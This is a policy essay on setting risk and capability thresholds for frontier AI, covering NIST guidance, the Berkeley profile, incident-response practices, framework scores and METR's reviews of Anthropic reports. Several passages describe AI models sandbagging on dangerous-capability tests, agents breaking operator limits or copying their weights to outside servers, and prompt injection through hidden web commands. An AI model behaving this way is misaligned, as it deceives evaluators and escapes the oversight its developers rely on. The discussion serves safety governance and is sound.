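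A model's ability is only one part of the risk, which also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get access to it, and how well society has prepared. A threshold that is strict enough for a model in a hundred vetted laboratories may be far too lax for one that anybody can download. Without a common unit, a developer could set its biology threshold at a much higher level of risk than its cybersecurity threshold and not notice. Koessler and colleagues think companies may also set thresholds that are too restrictive if they consider only whether harm is possible and not how likely it is.

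Capability thresholds are also a poor fit for harms that don't show up in a model's performance. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of risks to fundamental rights. These thresholds are a poor fit for slow damage to a society too, because a test of one model can't show how many courts will come to depend on it.

Another advantage of a risk threshold is that people can agree on it before they know how much risk a model carries. Once the model is finished and customers are waiting, its developer has a strong incentive to decide that whatever risk it carries is acceptable.

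Koessler and colleagues recommend using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A company would first set a risk threshold, then model how capabilities could lead to harm, and then set a capability threshold at the level where the risk would cross the risk threshold. It would base its decisions about development and release mainly on the capability threshold. The risk threshold would inform those decisions but not determine them, at least until risk estimates become more reliable. Schuett and colleagues gave NIST similar advice when it drafted guidance on misuse.

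The biology example from earlier shows how the conversion works and where it fails. Without AI, ten people tried each year, an average of 2 per cent of them could do the laboratory work, and the yearly risk of an epidemic was 1 in 500. Each extra percentage point of laboratory success therefore adds 1 in 1,000 to that yearly risk. We also assume that each epidemic would kill a million people.

| Yearly risk the model may add | Highest acceptable success rate in the laboratory |
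|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% |
| 1 in 100 million | 2.00001% |

An uplift study with a few hundred volunteers could probably distinguish a success rate of 12 per cent from one of 2 per cent. Distinguishing 3 per cent from 2 per cent would take several thousand volunteers, and no study could detect the change in the last row. So the only capability threshold a developer could easily test corresponds to a risk a million times higher than the extended industrial limit. Safeguards would have to provide the rest of the reduction, and the developer would have to test those instead. The thresholds also depend on a guess about how many people attempt an attack each year. If a hundred people tried instead of ten, the 12 per cent threshold in the first row would fall to 3 per cent.

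### Added to what?

In this example, the risk was 200,000 times the extended industrial limit before AI added to it. It would be unfair to hold a developer responsible for all of it, so developers often measure only marginal risk, the amount a model adds. Koessler and colleagues think this suits existing dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, but not new ones such as loss of control, where the whole risk comes from AI. They also want the increase stated in absolute terms, since a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks would mean far more deaths than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

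Choosing a baseline for measuring a model's added risk is difficult. Some developers use human performance or an earlier state of the world, according to Ziosi and colleagues, but a baseline taken from a company's own previous model or a competitor's changes with every release. If four developers each released two models a year, and every release raised the yearly risk of an epidemic by a tenth compared with the release before it, that risk would more than double in a year.

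| Release | Yearly risk | Added since the previous release | Added since before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20% | – | – |
| 1st | 0.22% | 0.02 points | 0.02 points |
| 8th, after one year | 0.43% | 0.04 points | 0.23 points |
| 16th, after two years | 0.92% | 0.08 points | 0.72 points |
| 24th, after three years | 1.97% | 0.18 points | 1.77 points |

The risk rises almost tenfold in three years, though no single release raises it by more than a tenth. A rule that forbade any model from adding more than 0.2 percentage points to the previous release's risk would not stop any of the 24 releases. If the increase were instead measured from a fixed baseline before AI, the same rule would stop the eighth release.

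European transport regulation also compares new systems with existing ones, but requires that a new system introduce no more risk than the state of the art. The baseline can therefore stay level or fall. It would gradually rise only if the rule allowed small increases and then counted them as normal.

Developers have a serious argument for comparing their models' risks with those of competitors' models. If a rival's model already gives the same dangerous help to anyone who asks, holding back a second model protects very few people. But the rival can make the same argument about its own next release. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. A fixed baseline of what people can do without AI prevents this, though it will become harder to estimate every year as fewer people remember how to work that way.

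### What developers and the EU code have chosen

In practice, developers mostly use capability thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues describe two ways of using them. Meta's framework treats them as tripwires that can stop development or release, and gives few details about safeguards. In Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks, each higher level of capability triggers stricter safety and security measures.

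Few of these thresholds rest on a stated limit for risk. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining a risk tolerance. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Several developers measured risk relative to their competitors. Most kept discretion over major steps, saying for example that they "may consider" pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto. The frameworks therefore still have the gaps in NIST's instruction that they were supposed to fill.

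The scores need careful interpretation because the criteria come from a framework by SaferAI, which also ran the study. The criteria require a risk tolerance stated in terms of probability and severity, so a developer that distrusts such estimates will score badly even if its capability thresholds are good. The study also graded published commitments rather than conduct. Still, a threshold that depends on the word "severe" is weak, whether it limits risk or capability, and developers could do better with existing methods. The median overall score was 18 per cent, but a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

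Under the EU code of practice, developers should set acceptance criteria but don't have to express risk as a number. According to Ziosi and colleagues, they can use a qualitative score such as "moderate", a matrix, or a range of probabilities and losses in euros. The code's strictest requirement is a safety margin to allow for a model that improves after its assessment, tests that miss some of its capabilities, and users who get around safeguards. In the biology example, a developer might act at a laboratory success rate of 7 per cent instead of 12. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' own frameworks often leave out such margins.

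Developers also tend to judge each risk separately, so a company could meet almost any limit by dividing its scenarios finely enough. US regulators once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers of a rocket launch, then replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The total allowed risk stayed about the same, but it no longer depended on how anyone sorted the dangers.

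In California, letting developers set the limit may also encourage them to write vague frameworks, unless officials specify what a framework must contain. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and a precise limit is easier to violate than a promise to avoid "severe" risk. Violations of a precise limit are also easier to detect.

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set risk thresholds, though regulators would need a lot of expertise to check companies' estimates and might have to make their own. A regulator could also set one limit for the whole industry and divide it among the developers. If five companies instead each met a separate limit of one in 100 million, the public would face a total risk of one in 20 million, and no single company could bring that down to one in 100 million.

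## Adapting the NIST framework to frontier models

NIST could not impose such a limit, because it writes guidance and doesn't regulate developers. Researchers have pressed it since 2021 to give developers fuller advice on catastrophic risk. A proposal that circulated in November 2026 would have NIST help set safeguards that developers must adopt.

### From the concept paper to version 1.0

NIST began work on the AI RMF in July 2021 by asking the public for information. In reply, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute asked NIST to consider catastrophic risks explicitly and to put risks to society "front and center". He suggested using the usual formula, risk equals probability times consequence, but counting consequences to society as well as to the organisation. In the earlier example of the $200 million precaution, that change raises the expected yearly loss from $30 million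 to $1.3 billion.

Baum conceded that many developers couldn't accurately estimate the probability of a rare or novel event. He thought they might be better at judging particular factors that raise or lower a risk, and suggested that NIST do research to fill the gap. He also warned that a framework based only on current systems would miss the dangers of later ones.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* followed in December 2021 and partly addressed this. It gives "long-term, low probability, systemic, and high impact" effects as an example of what makes AI risk hard to manage. For catastrophic risks to society, it proposes considering both the aggregate risk from improbable effects with severe consequences and alignment, which means making sure that ever more powerful systems pursue the goals people intend.

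The word "aggregate" matters because a single organisation can't see the total risk. Suppose 1,000 companies each run a system with a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of causing a disaster. Each company could reasonably put this near the bottom of its risk register. But if the systems fail independently, the chance that at least one causes a disaster each year is about 1 in 100.

In the concept paper, NIST also aimed for guidance that "the greatest number of individuals and organizations" could understand and use, whatever their sector. This aim worked against including guidance on catastrophic risks, because few of those users would ever need advice on preventing a pandemic.

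NIST released a first draft of the framework in March 2022. That June, the Foundation for American Innovation published *NIST’s Artificial Intelligence Framework Should Address Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks* (2022), a blog post summarising a comment that its author had sent to NIST anonymously. The author wanted these risks to be central to the framework and cited Covid-19 as a lesson in failing to prepare for an unlikely disaster. The post's examples were autonomous weapons and AI that supports decisions in energy, transport and healthcare.

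NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) kept most of the adjectives that the 2021 concept paper had used to identify the hardest risks, but applied them to all AI risks. Its executive summary says these risks can be probable or improbable, large or small in impact, long-term or short-term, and systemic or localized. The summary does not mention aggregate risk or alignment.

Elsewhere, version 1.0 does tell organisations to stop when catastrophic risks are present. But when Barrett and colleagues revised their proposal a month after version 1.0 came out, they judged that NIST still treated catastrophic risk more as a challenge for the framework than as a subject for detailed guidance. This may reflect NIST's wish for the framework to be widely used more than any view about catastrophe, since a sentence about ever more powerful systems does not help most of the businesses it hoped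 to reach.

### The 2022 Berkeley proposal

Barrett and colleagues had assumed that NIST might lack the resources to write in-depth guidance on catastrophic risk for version 1.0. They therefore drafted some themselves, in small pieces that NIST could insert. Because they wanted NIST to adopt the text, they chose criteria that they expected the agency and its main stakeholders to care about:

- users can understand the guidance and act on it, at a reasonable cost and without holding back beneficial AI;
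- it rests on established practices and on sources that reviewers such as the National Academies would probably accept;
- it fits NIST's other publications, international standards and the EU's AI Act, which was then a draft;
- it works within the enterprise risk management that many businesses and agencies already use;
- someone can measure the result, or at least check a written record of it;
- NIST could reject one piece and keep the rest, and people could still use each piece appropriately ten years later.

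Guidance had to meet every criterion. Any issue that failed one went onto a list for later versions or separate publications.

The criterion on enterprise risk management made the guidance easier to adopt, since a company could add catastrophic scenarios to a risk register it already kept. It also meant that a million deaths could be reported to the board as a legal liability. Barrett and colleagues avoided one part of this problem by using "risk" only for harmful events. ISO's wider definition also covers good outcomes, so a manager using it could count the profits from an early release as part of the same risk as the danger.

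The criterion on written records is more useful for tail risk. Nobody can measure the probability of a pandemic that starts with a model's advice. But an auditor can use these records to check whether the developer looked for ways its model could contribute to one and what it did about them, though complete records don't prove that the model is safe.

Four subjects passed: unintended uses and misuses, catastrophic risk in the scope of assessments, human rights, and reporting. The part of the proposal on scope covers both the Map function, where assessors identify and rate impacts, and the Govern function, where leaders set policy. An assessor is more likely to keep an extreme but improbable scenario on the list if company policy requires it. This part also includes the impact scale from the earlier section on ranking.

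The postponed subjects included several that bear most directly on loss of control. Barrett and colleagues wanted ways to measure how well a system's behaviour matches its designers' goals, how widely people can apply it, and how far it could improve itself, but none was ready for version 1.0. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a blueprint for federal AI rules, there are still no metrics for loss of control or for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up their own development.

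Barrett and colleagues also recommended a separate profile for the most advanced general-purpose models. One such model can serve many sectors, so a single flaw could cause failures in several high-stakes fields at once. These models may also have unexpected abilities and dangers. A profile could address both problems without burdening the main framework with guidance that small businesses would not need.

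### What the Berkeley profile adds

The Berkeley group then wrote the profile itself, with a first version in 2023. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) is version 1.1, and is mainly for developers of the largest and most advanced models. Its minimum for all users is nine priority steps. These steps change the AI RMF most in six of its subcategories, the numbered outcomes into which NIST divides each function.

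| Subcategory | In the AI RMF | Added by the profile | Framing of the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1.1 | Understand the system's purposes, users, setting and possible effects | Identify foreseeable misuse and abuse, such as help with weapons, and the effects on people | Hazard-based and harm-based |
| Map 1.5 | Determine and document the organisation's risk tolerances | Set thresholds that prevent unacceptable risks | Mainly harm-based |
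| Map 5.1 | Record the likelihood and magnitude of each impact | Establish whether the model could have severe or catastrophic impacts, and how | Harm-based and hazard-based |
| Measure 3.2 | Consider ways to track risks that are hard to measure | Track important risks even if nobody can measure them yet | Hazard-based |
| Manage 1.1 | Decide whether the system meets its objectives and should proceed | Check or update every priority step before major stages or investments | Enterprise |
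| Govern 2.1 | Document who is responsible for what | Take on tasks for which the organisation is much better placed than others in the supply chain | Hazard-based |

For example, a developer might be planning a model with much stronger abilities in biology. Under Map 1.1 in the AI RMF, the developer could concentrate on drug researchers and the laboratories where they will use the model. Under the profile, it must also describe the people who might use the model to make a weapon, so the assessment includes hostile users before anyone rates a risk.

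Under Map 5.1, the developer has to examine how the model could contribute to a catastrophe. In NIST's wording, assessors are to judge impacts partly from past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and outside feedback, which are little help with a disaster that has never happened. The profile adds factors that assessors can look for in advance, including failures that could affect several fields at once, damage to democratic processes, an ability to deceive people, and loss of understanding and control of a system in the real world.

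Version 1.1 also adds sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities, and situational awareness, which could help it recognise the test. Both show why Measure 3.2 matters. A developer can't easily measure a model's tendency to hide what it can do, because the model would be distorting the measurements. NIST tells organisations to consider approaches to tracking such risks, while the profile requires developers to track the important ones.

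The framing changes most clearly in Map 1.5. NIST's version concerns the organisation's risk tolerance, which a company could set by considering only its own losses. The profile's version instead concerns whether a risk is unacceptable, which raises the question of who would suffer, though the developer still answers that question itself. Barrett and colleagues give NIST's instruction to stop when catastrophic risks are present as their example, so it also lacks a numerical threshold.

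The most practical change may be in Manage 1.1. Companies already hold formal reviews before they commit large sums, and the profile uses these reviews to decide whether it is safe to continue. The biology developer would hold one before the main training run and another before release. The earlier review is especially useful for loss of control, since a model working inside the company could cause harm long before any customer sees it. But developers can't test a model before they train it, so the early decision has to rest on smaller models and forecasts.

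Govern 2.1 deals with gaps in the supply chain, such as the earlier case of a developer and a customer who each assume that the other has tested the model with laboratory software. The profile's rule is that the party with substantially better information or ability should take the task. That doesn't clearly settle this case, because the developer knows the model and the customer knows the software, but the rule would at least oblige them to discuss who should do the testing.

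Version 1.1 doesn't settle how to treat AI agents, which Barrett and colleagues list among the issues for future versions. It also focuses more than its predecessor on models rather than the systems that other companies build on them. Guidance for a coding agent with access to its developer's infrastructure needs to cover permissions, monitoring and shutdown as well as what the agent's model can do. Federal agencies began to provide some of that guidance in 2026.

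### Misuse guidance and the revision of the AI RMF

NIST's first attempt at guidance for models with catastrophic potential was narrower than the Berkeley profile. Its 2024 draft, AI 800-1, was about managing the misuse of dual-use foundation models. It took its definition of these models from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025. The definition covered general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the values a model learns in training) and high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The order's examples were helping with mass-casualty weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The definition therefore included models that could escape control, although the guidance was about misuse.

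Schuett and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, thought that developers would struggle to tell which models the draft covered. They estimated that developers had publicly released at least 180 models of the required type and size. They believed that few of these, if any, posed a serious risk, but that others might disagree and some companies might take needless precautions. They suggested that NIST name some clear cases and deliberately leave the rest ambiguous, since nobody knew exactly which models were dangerous. For example, the draft would probably cover a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it would exclude one that handles only images.

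A limit on computing power is easy to check, but it can miss a small model that is dangerous in one specialised area. Schuett and colleagues therefore wanted NIST to note that parts of the guidance might suit biological design tools, which help scientists design proteins, for example, and may not count as foundation models.

They also wanted the demands on developers to rise with the danger their models pose. Developers of the most capable models would adopt a full safety framework and prepare a safety case before release. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers of weaker models could follow a lighter version. This makes the guidance proportionate in a hazard-based way, because a developer's duties depend on what the model can do rather than on the company's size or appetite for risk.

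AI 800-1 has since become less prominent. In slides from March on its AI work, NIST (2026) listed newer documents in the same series, on automated evaluations, statistical methods for evaluations and monitoring after deployment, but not AI 800-1. The November 2026 draft on uplift studies also suggests that the agency is concentrating on how to test models.

The AI RMF itself is under revision for different reasons. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. This instruction doesn't mention catastrophic risk, so it neither requires NIST to extend the framework to frontier models nor prevents it from doing so.

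The deletions could still affect the largest risks. Misinformation and climate change are two of the ways AI might damage a whole society without any single accident. AI 600-1, NIST's profile for generative AI, includes three mass-casualty or society-wide risks: weapons, information integrity and environmental impacts. The White House's instruction names only the AI RMF, but if NIST also applied it to AI 600-1, weapons could be the only one of the three left.

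NIST listed the revised AI RMF among its future work in March 2026, and in August its website still described the new version as in progress. Developers therefore have only the 2023 text to work from, more than a year after the order to change it.

NIST is preparing a profile to help critical infrastructure operators choose risk management practices when they use AI. It released a concept note for the profile on 7 April 2026, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. Many catastrophic scenarios involve harm to the systems these operators run, and the operators can take precautions that a frontier developer can't. A dam operator, for example, can deny AI systems any access to the gate controls, which protects people downstream whatever is wrong with the model. But an operator that assesses only its own plant won't notice if most of its neighbours rely on the same model, so there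 could still be no one responsible for addressing correlated failures.

### Incidents in training and evaluation

The most specific federal guidance on loss of control, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026), is about cybersecurity as much as AI. NIST's AI centre wrote it jointly with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Its ten practices are voluntary and build on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework.

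| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Put technical controls in place; get staff and the organisation ready to respond |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; test and secure the monitors themselves |
| Respond | Collect and analyse evidence; limit and shut down unwanted activity |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work |
| Report | Coordinate with those affected; notify the government; share information publicly |

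The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system or its data is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. A control incident may not involve hacking. For example, the agent could move a machine, contact outsiders or make a payment without permission.

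This definition is hazard-based. An incident "may or may not affect an external party", so an agent that copies itself to a forbidden server counts even if the developer quickly deletes the copy and nobody is harmed. The practices also cover near-misses, which are events that could foreseeably have become incidents but didn't.

Near-misses can supply some of the evidence that catastrophes cannot. A developer that recorded 196 near-misses and four incidents could estimate that about 2 per cent of such events get past its controls. It would know more than a developer with only a clean record, but it still wouldn't know what share of incidents might end in catastrophe, and it would have missed any event its monitors didn't detect.

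The technical advice is that developers should give agents only the access they need, restrict communication between agents, and allow network connections only to approved destinations where possible. They should be especially careful with any channel through which an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model unobserved. They should also assume that agents will frequently find and exploit badly configured systems.

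Under that last assumption, a developer designs its safeguards as if the agent will try to evade them, which avoids the earlier problem of estimating how likely an attempt is. Like the worst-case assumption in STPA, this makes the safeguards stronger but doesn't help the developer decide how much to spend on them.

The word "uninstructed" in the definition excludes cases where an attacker directs the agent, for example by hiding commands in a web page that it reads. If two agents copied the same weights, one on its own and the other under an attacker's direction, only the first would have caused a control incident. The distinction helps an engineer find the cause, since the two cases need different fixes. But a developer that counted only control incidents would leave out misuse, including help with a biological weapon.

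Developers also have to set their own incident severity scores, because the agencies list these as an area for future work. One company could rate an escaped agent as minor while another rates the same event as critical. Until they share a scale, outsiders will have trouble comparing their records or spotting trends across the industry.

NIST is also looking at incidents more broadly. Its bulletin of 2 November, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), announces a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Future work includes updating NIST's guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and dividing responsibilities more clearly between developers, deployers and users. The Berkeley profile's addition to Govern 2.1 addresses the same division, so the problem is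 evidently still unresolved.

### Hazard levels like those for nuclear sites

All of these documents leave the developer to decide which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which circulated in November, would give those decisions to the government. It lists no author, sponsor or bill number, so it is a policy outline with no legal standing.

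NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would together define a scale of hazard levels for AI, with required safeguards at each level. They would model it on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear hazards and the biosafety levels of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months, with a plan for implementing it.

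Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants. They would have full access to facilities and models and check safeguards while models were still in development. They would examine national security matters, not content moderation or business decisions.

A third part deals with AI for high-risk military and intelligence work. Developers would have to assess the risks, submit to independent testing, and tell the government about known risks and serious incidents. A company could face penalties and civil liability if it knowingly concealed serious risks, recklessly ignored warning signs or misrepresented its system's safety, but apparently not if it made an honest mistake, even a disastrous one.

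The hazard-based scale addresses several problems with ranking and tolerance. A developer couldn't move its model to a lower level by arguing that a pandemic is improbable or that its own losses couldn't exceed the company's value. All developers would also have to meet the same limits, which the AI RMF doesn't require. The proposal would in effect turn capability thresholds into public rules, instead of letting the companies that profit from generous thresholds set them.

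The nuclear comparison works less well for measurement. The hazard category of a nuclear site depends largely on how much radioactive material it holds, which inspectors can measure. Evaluators have to infer a model's ability to help with a weapon from tests, and the results may be too low if they use poor methods or the model hides what it can do. Unlike nuclear material, a model can also gain new abilities when a customer connects it to laboratory software, so an AI system might need a new rating each time someone adds a tool.

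Loss of control would be the hardest of the three dangers to place on the scale, because it depends on a model's tendencies and the access people give it as well as its abilities. Tests against real incidents would help with the lower levels, where developers have seen agents break their limits. The top level would have no incidents to draw on, so it would rest on the same judgements that companies make now, although independent officials would make them. The scale also leaves out slow damage to a society, which a model that thousands of courts rely on could cause even if it were harmless by every measure of national security.

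### The case against extending the framework

The simplest argument against extending the AI RMF is that companies can ignore it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups criticised voluntary measures in general on these grounds, telling Senate leaders in September that transparency agreements with AI companies would keep falling short without binding federal standards. They argued that the government should set those standards and require independent audits. Voluntary arrangements can also be hard for outsiders to judge. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not published the voluntary testing framework it had finalised in August.

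Voluntary guidance can still gain some force. Barrett and colleagues point out that courts and insurers may treat use of the AI RMF as evidence of due care, and that legislators sometimes turn such guidance into law. California already requires large developers to describe how they approach incorporating national standards into their safety frameworks. The content of the guidance therefore matters, because a vague standard could protect a careless developer that can show a court it followed NIST's advice. This is a reason to write either specific guidance on catastrophic risk or none, rather than leave a few general sentences in place.

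Another objection is that the AI RMF is meant for all kinds of organisations. Suppose 10,000 organisations use it and ten of them are frontier developers. If new guidance led each organisation to spend 20 hours on catastrophic scenarios, the ten developers would account for only 200 of the 200,000 hours spent. Small companies might also stop using the framework if they had to document pandemic risks before installing a chatbot.

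This is a strong argument against putting the material in the main framework, but not against putting it in a profile, which only the relevant organisations need to read. Other organisations, such as hospitals and power companies, could suffer or spread a catastrophe that began with somebody else's model, so they need guidance too, though of a different kind. The planned infrastructure profile may be the right place for it.

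The most serious objection is that guidance on dangers nobody can measure might encourage paperwork instead of safety. NIST itself excluded "speculative risks" from AI 600-1. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly finds that the severe-risk evaluations, third-party audits and comparable transparency reports in federal proposals all depend on methods or institutions that do not yet exist, including a supply of certified assessors. It argues that the blueprint it criticises "compresses what will be a multi-year build into single sentences". The November proposal allows six months for a complete hazard scale, which looks optimistic by comparison.

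A poor standard could also be difficult to withdraw once contracts and court decisions depend on it. Barrett and colleagues wanted guidance that would last ten years, which is hard when developers replace their models every few months. A list of forbidden capabilities might be out of date before NIST finished reviewing comments on the draft.

But not all guidance needs reliable measurement. A developer doesn't need to know the probability of a catastrophe to restrict an agent's access, report a near-miss or record who has the authority to stop a model. NIST is also better informed than it was in 2021. Its AI centre evaluates models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, and agreements with frontier developers give it privileged access to models before and after release. It shares some of the results confidentially, so outsiders can't judge how strong the evidence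 is.

The lack of evidence is therefore a better reason to do the work in stages than to skip it. NIST could issue guidance on responsibilities, access and incident reports now, and add capability thresholds as tests improve. The drawback is that developers would keep choosing their own thresholds in the meantime, possibly for years if the Institute for Security and Technology is right about the pace.

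## Checking whether an assessment has covered catastrophic risk

Developers choose their own thresholds, but somebody else has to check their work. The reviewer may be an auditor, an official or a member of the developer's own board, and will usually have a few weeks to review a finished document with little of the data behind it. Nobody can establish in that time that a model is safe, but a few checks can show whether the people who wrote the assessment took rare and enormous losses seriously.

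| Check | Evidence to ask for | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The firm records losses to outsiders as such | One severe scenario as the engineer wrote it and as the board received it | Deaths appear only as lawsuits, fines or bad publicity |
| Severe scenarios stay on the register even if nobody can measure them | Last year's register, with the reason for each removal | An entry has gone without a reason, or has no test planned and no date for review |
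| Estimates state the chance that the reasoning is wrong | The assumptions that matter most, and the result if each is false | A single figure, or a range that reflects only sampling error |
| A named person can stop deployment | The written authority, and the record of a drill or a real stop | A committee "may consider" a pause |
| Someone outside the firm has tested the claims | The reviewer's contract, and a list of what the firm withheld | The reviewer saw only the finished report, or the firm could veto the findings |

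A risk may be rightly removed from the register if a good test has shown that the model can't do what someone feared. The reviewer should ask to see that test.

Documents are poor evidence that anyone can stop a model. A reviewer can test this better with a drill, such as asking the safety team to shut down a test agent at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. If the team needs 40 minutes to reach someone with the authority to do it, and a real agent could copy its weights to an outside server in ten, the shutdown would come too late to prevent the copying.

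A company could pass all five checks and still release a dangerous model, because the checks test whether people looked for ways a catastrophe could happen, not whether they found all of them. Failing a check is more informative. For example, directors who read only about legal costs can't have decided how many deaths the company should be willing to risk.

### How twelve frameworks scored

Outsiders rarely see a risk register, but they can read the safety frameworks that developers publish. Stelling and colleagues assessed these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from the practices of industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For example, they checked whether a company commits to safeguards of a stated strength for any model that reaches a stated level of danger. They gave each company a percentage on each criterion, 780 scores in all, supported each score with quotations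 and reasoning, and weighted the criteria to get a total.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The last column below breaks down the 54 per cent a company could score by copying its peers.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
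| Identification: finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation: tolerances and thresholds | 17% | 39% |

Governance has the widest gap, which Stelling and colleagues suggest is because developers can borrow practices from older industries. Appointing a risk officer requires no new research. Yet the median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, and only Anthropic described a similar position in detail. Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero on involving internal auditors.

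Other weaknesses will be harder to repair. Most companies scored near zero on looking for unidentified risks, because their frameworks concentrated on fixed categories such as weapons and cyberattacks. For loss of control, they typically described research they hoped to do, not safeguards. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, so a reviewer should compare each framework with its previous version.

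These scores show what a company has publicly promised, and so what outsiders can hold it to. They are much weaker evidence of what it does in practice. For example, a company that says an officer can halt any release would score higher than one that has no such rule but has halted two releases. It would do so even if everyone at the first company knew that using the power would end the officer's career. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that practice may differ from the documents, that scoring involves judgement, and that they assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were.

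The scores also go out of date. Anthropic had changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons by the time it published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August.

### METR's review of Anthropic's August report

Learning what a company does in practice requires access to it. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, had considerable access when it examined one section of Anthropic's August report, on the risks of using AI to automate research and development. If AI does much of the work of building AI, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has suitable safeguards. Anthropic's safety policy therefore includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate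 sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its early warning threshold by then.

The public and private versions of Anthropic's report also differed in tone. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.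 The public sentence was defensible, but it gave readers little idea of how close the company was to its own threshold.

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic said it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold. Both statements can be true because the card covers only that model. The review may not have prompted the announcement, because Anthropic had already told investors that it might "imminently meet" the threshold.

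Readers could not check much of METR's reasoning. In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason, since faster rivals could add to the danger, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more.

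METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A board that hires an auditor should ask for the auditor to have the same right, because without it readers can't distinguish a complete report from one with its worst findings removed. Another remedy is to show the evidence to officials. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress subpoena it.

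The companion study is also a good example of how to report doubt about a method. According to Brinsa, one index of benchmark scores had risen at about 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covered only uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumption about how hard the benchmark tasks were, the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A director who saw only the first interval would wrongly conclude that the data ruled out an acceleration of 1.2.

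METR's reviews of Anthropic during 2026 differed in what the evaluators could see and in how much control the company had over the text. Under an unpaid agreement, METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the danger that models pursue goals their developer didn't intend.

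| Published | What METR worked from | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| September, on Mythos 5.1 | Information from Anthropic, an interview, and ten working days of access to the model | Could review and edit it |
| October, on misalignment | Anthropic's internal report alone | Could veto or redact it, but redacted nothing |
| November, on automated research | The private report, internal data and staff interviews | Could redact non-public information |

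All three count as outside review, but the October review could test only whether Anthropic's argument was coherent, because METR had no separate evidence. Even in November, METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, so it depended on Anthropic's own measurements. Anthropic's August report also contains a review by Claude, which doesn't count as outside review because Claude is Anthropic's own product.

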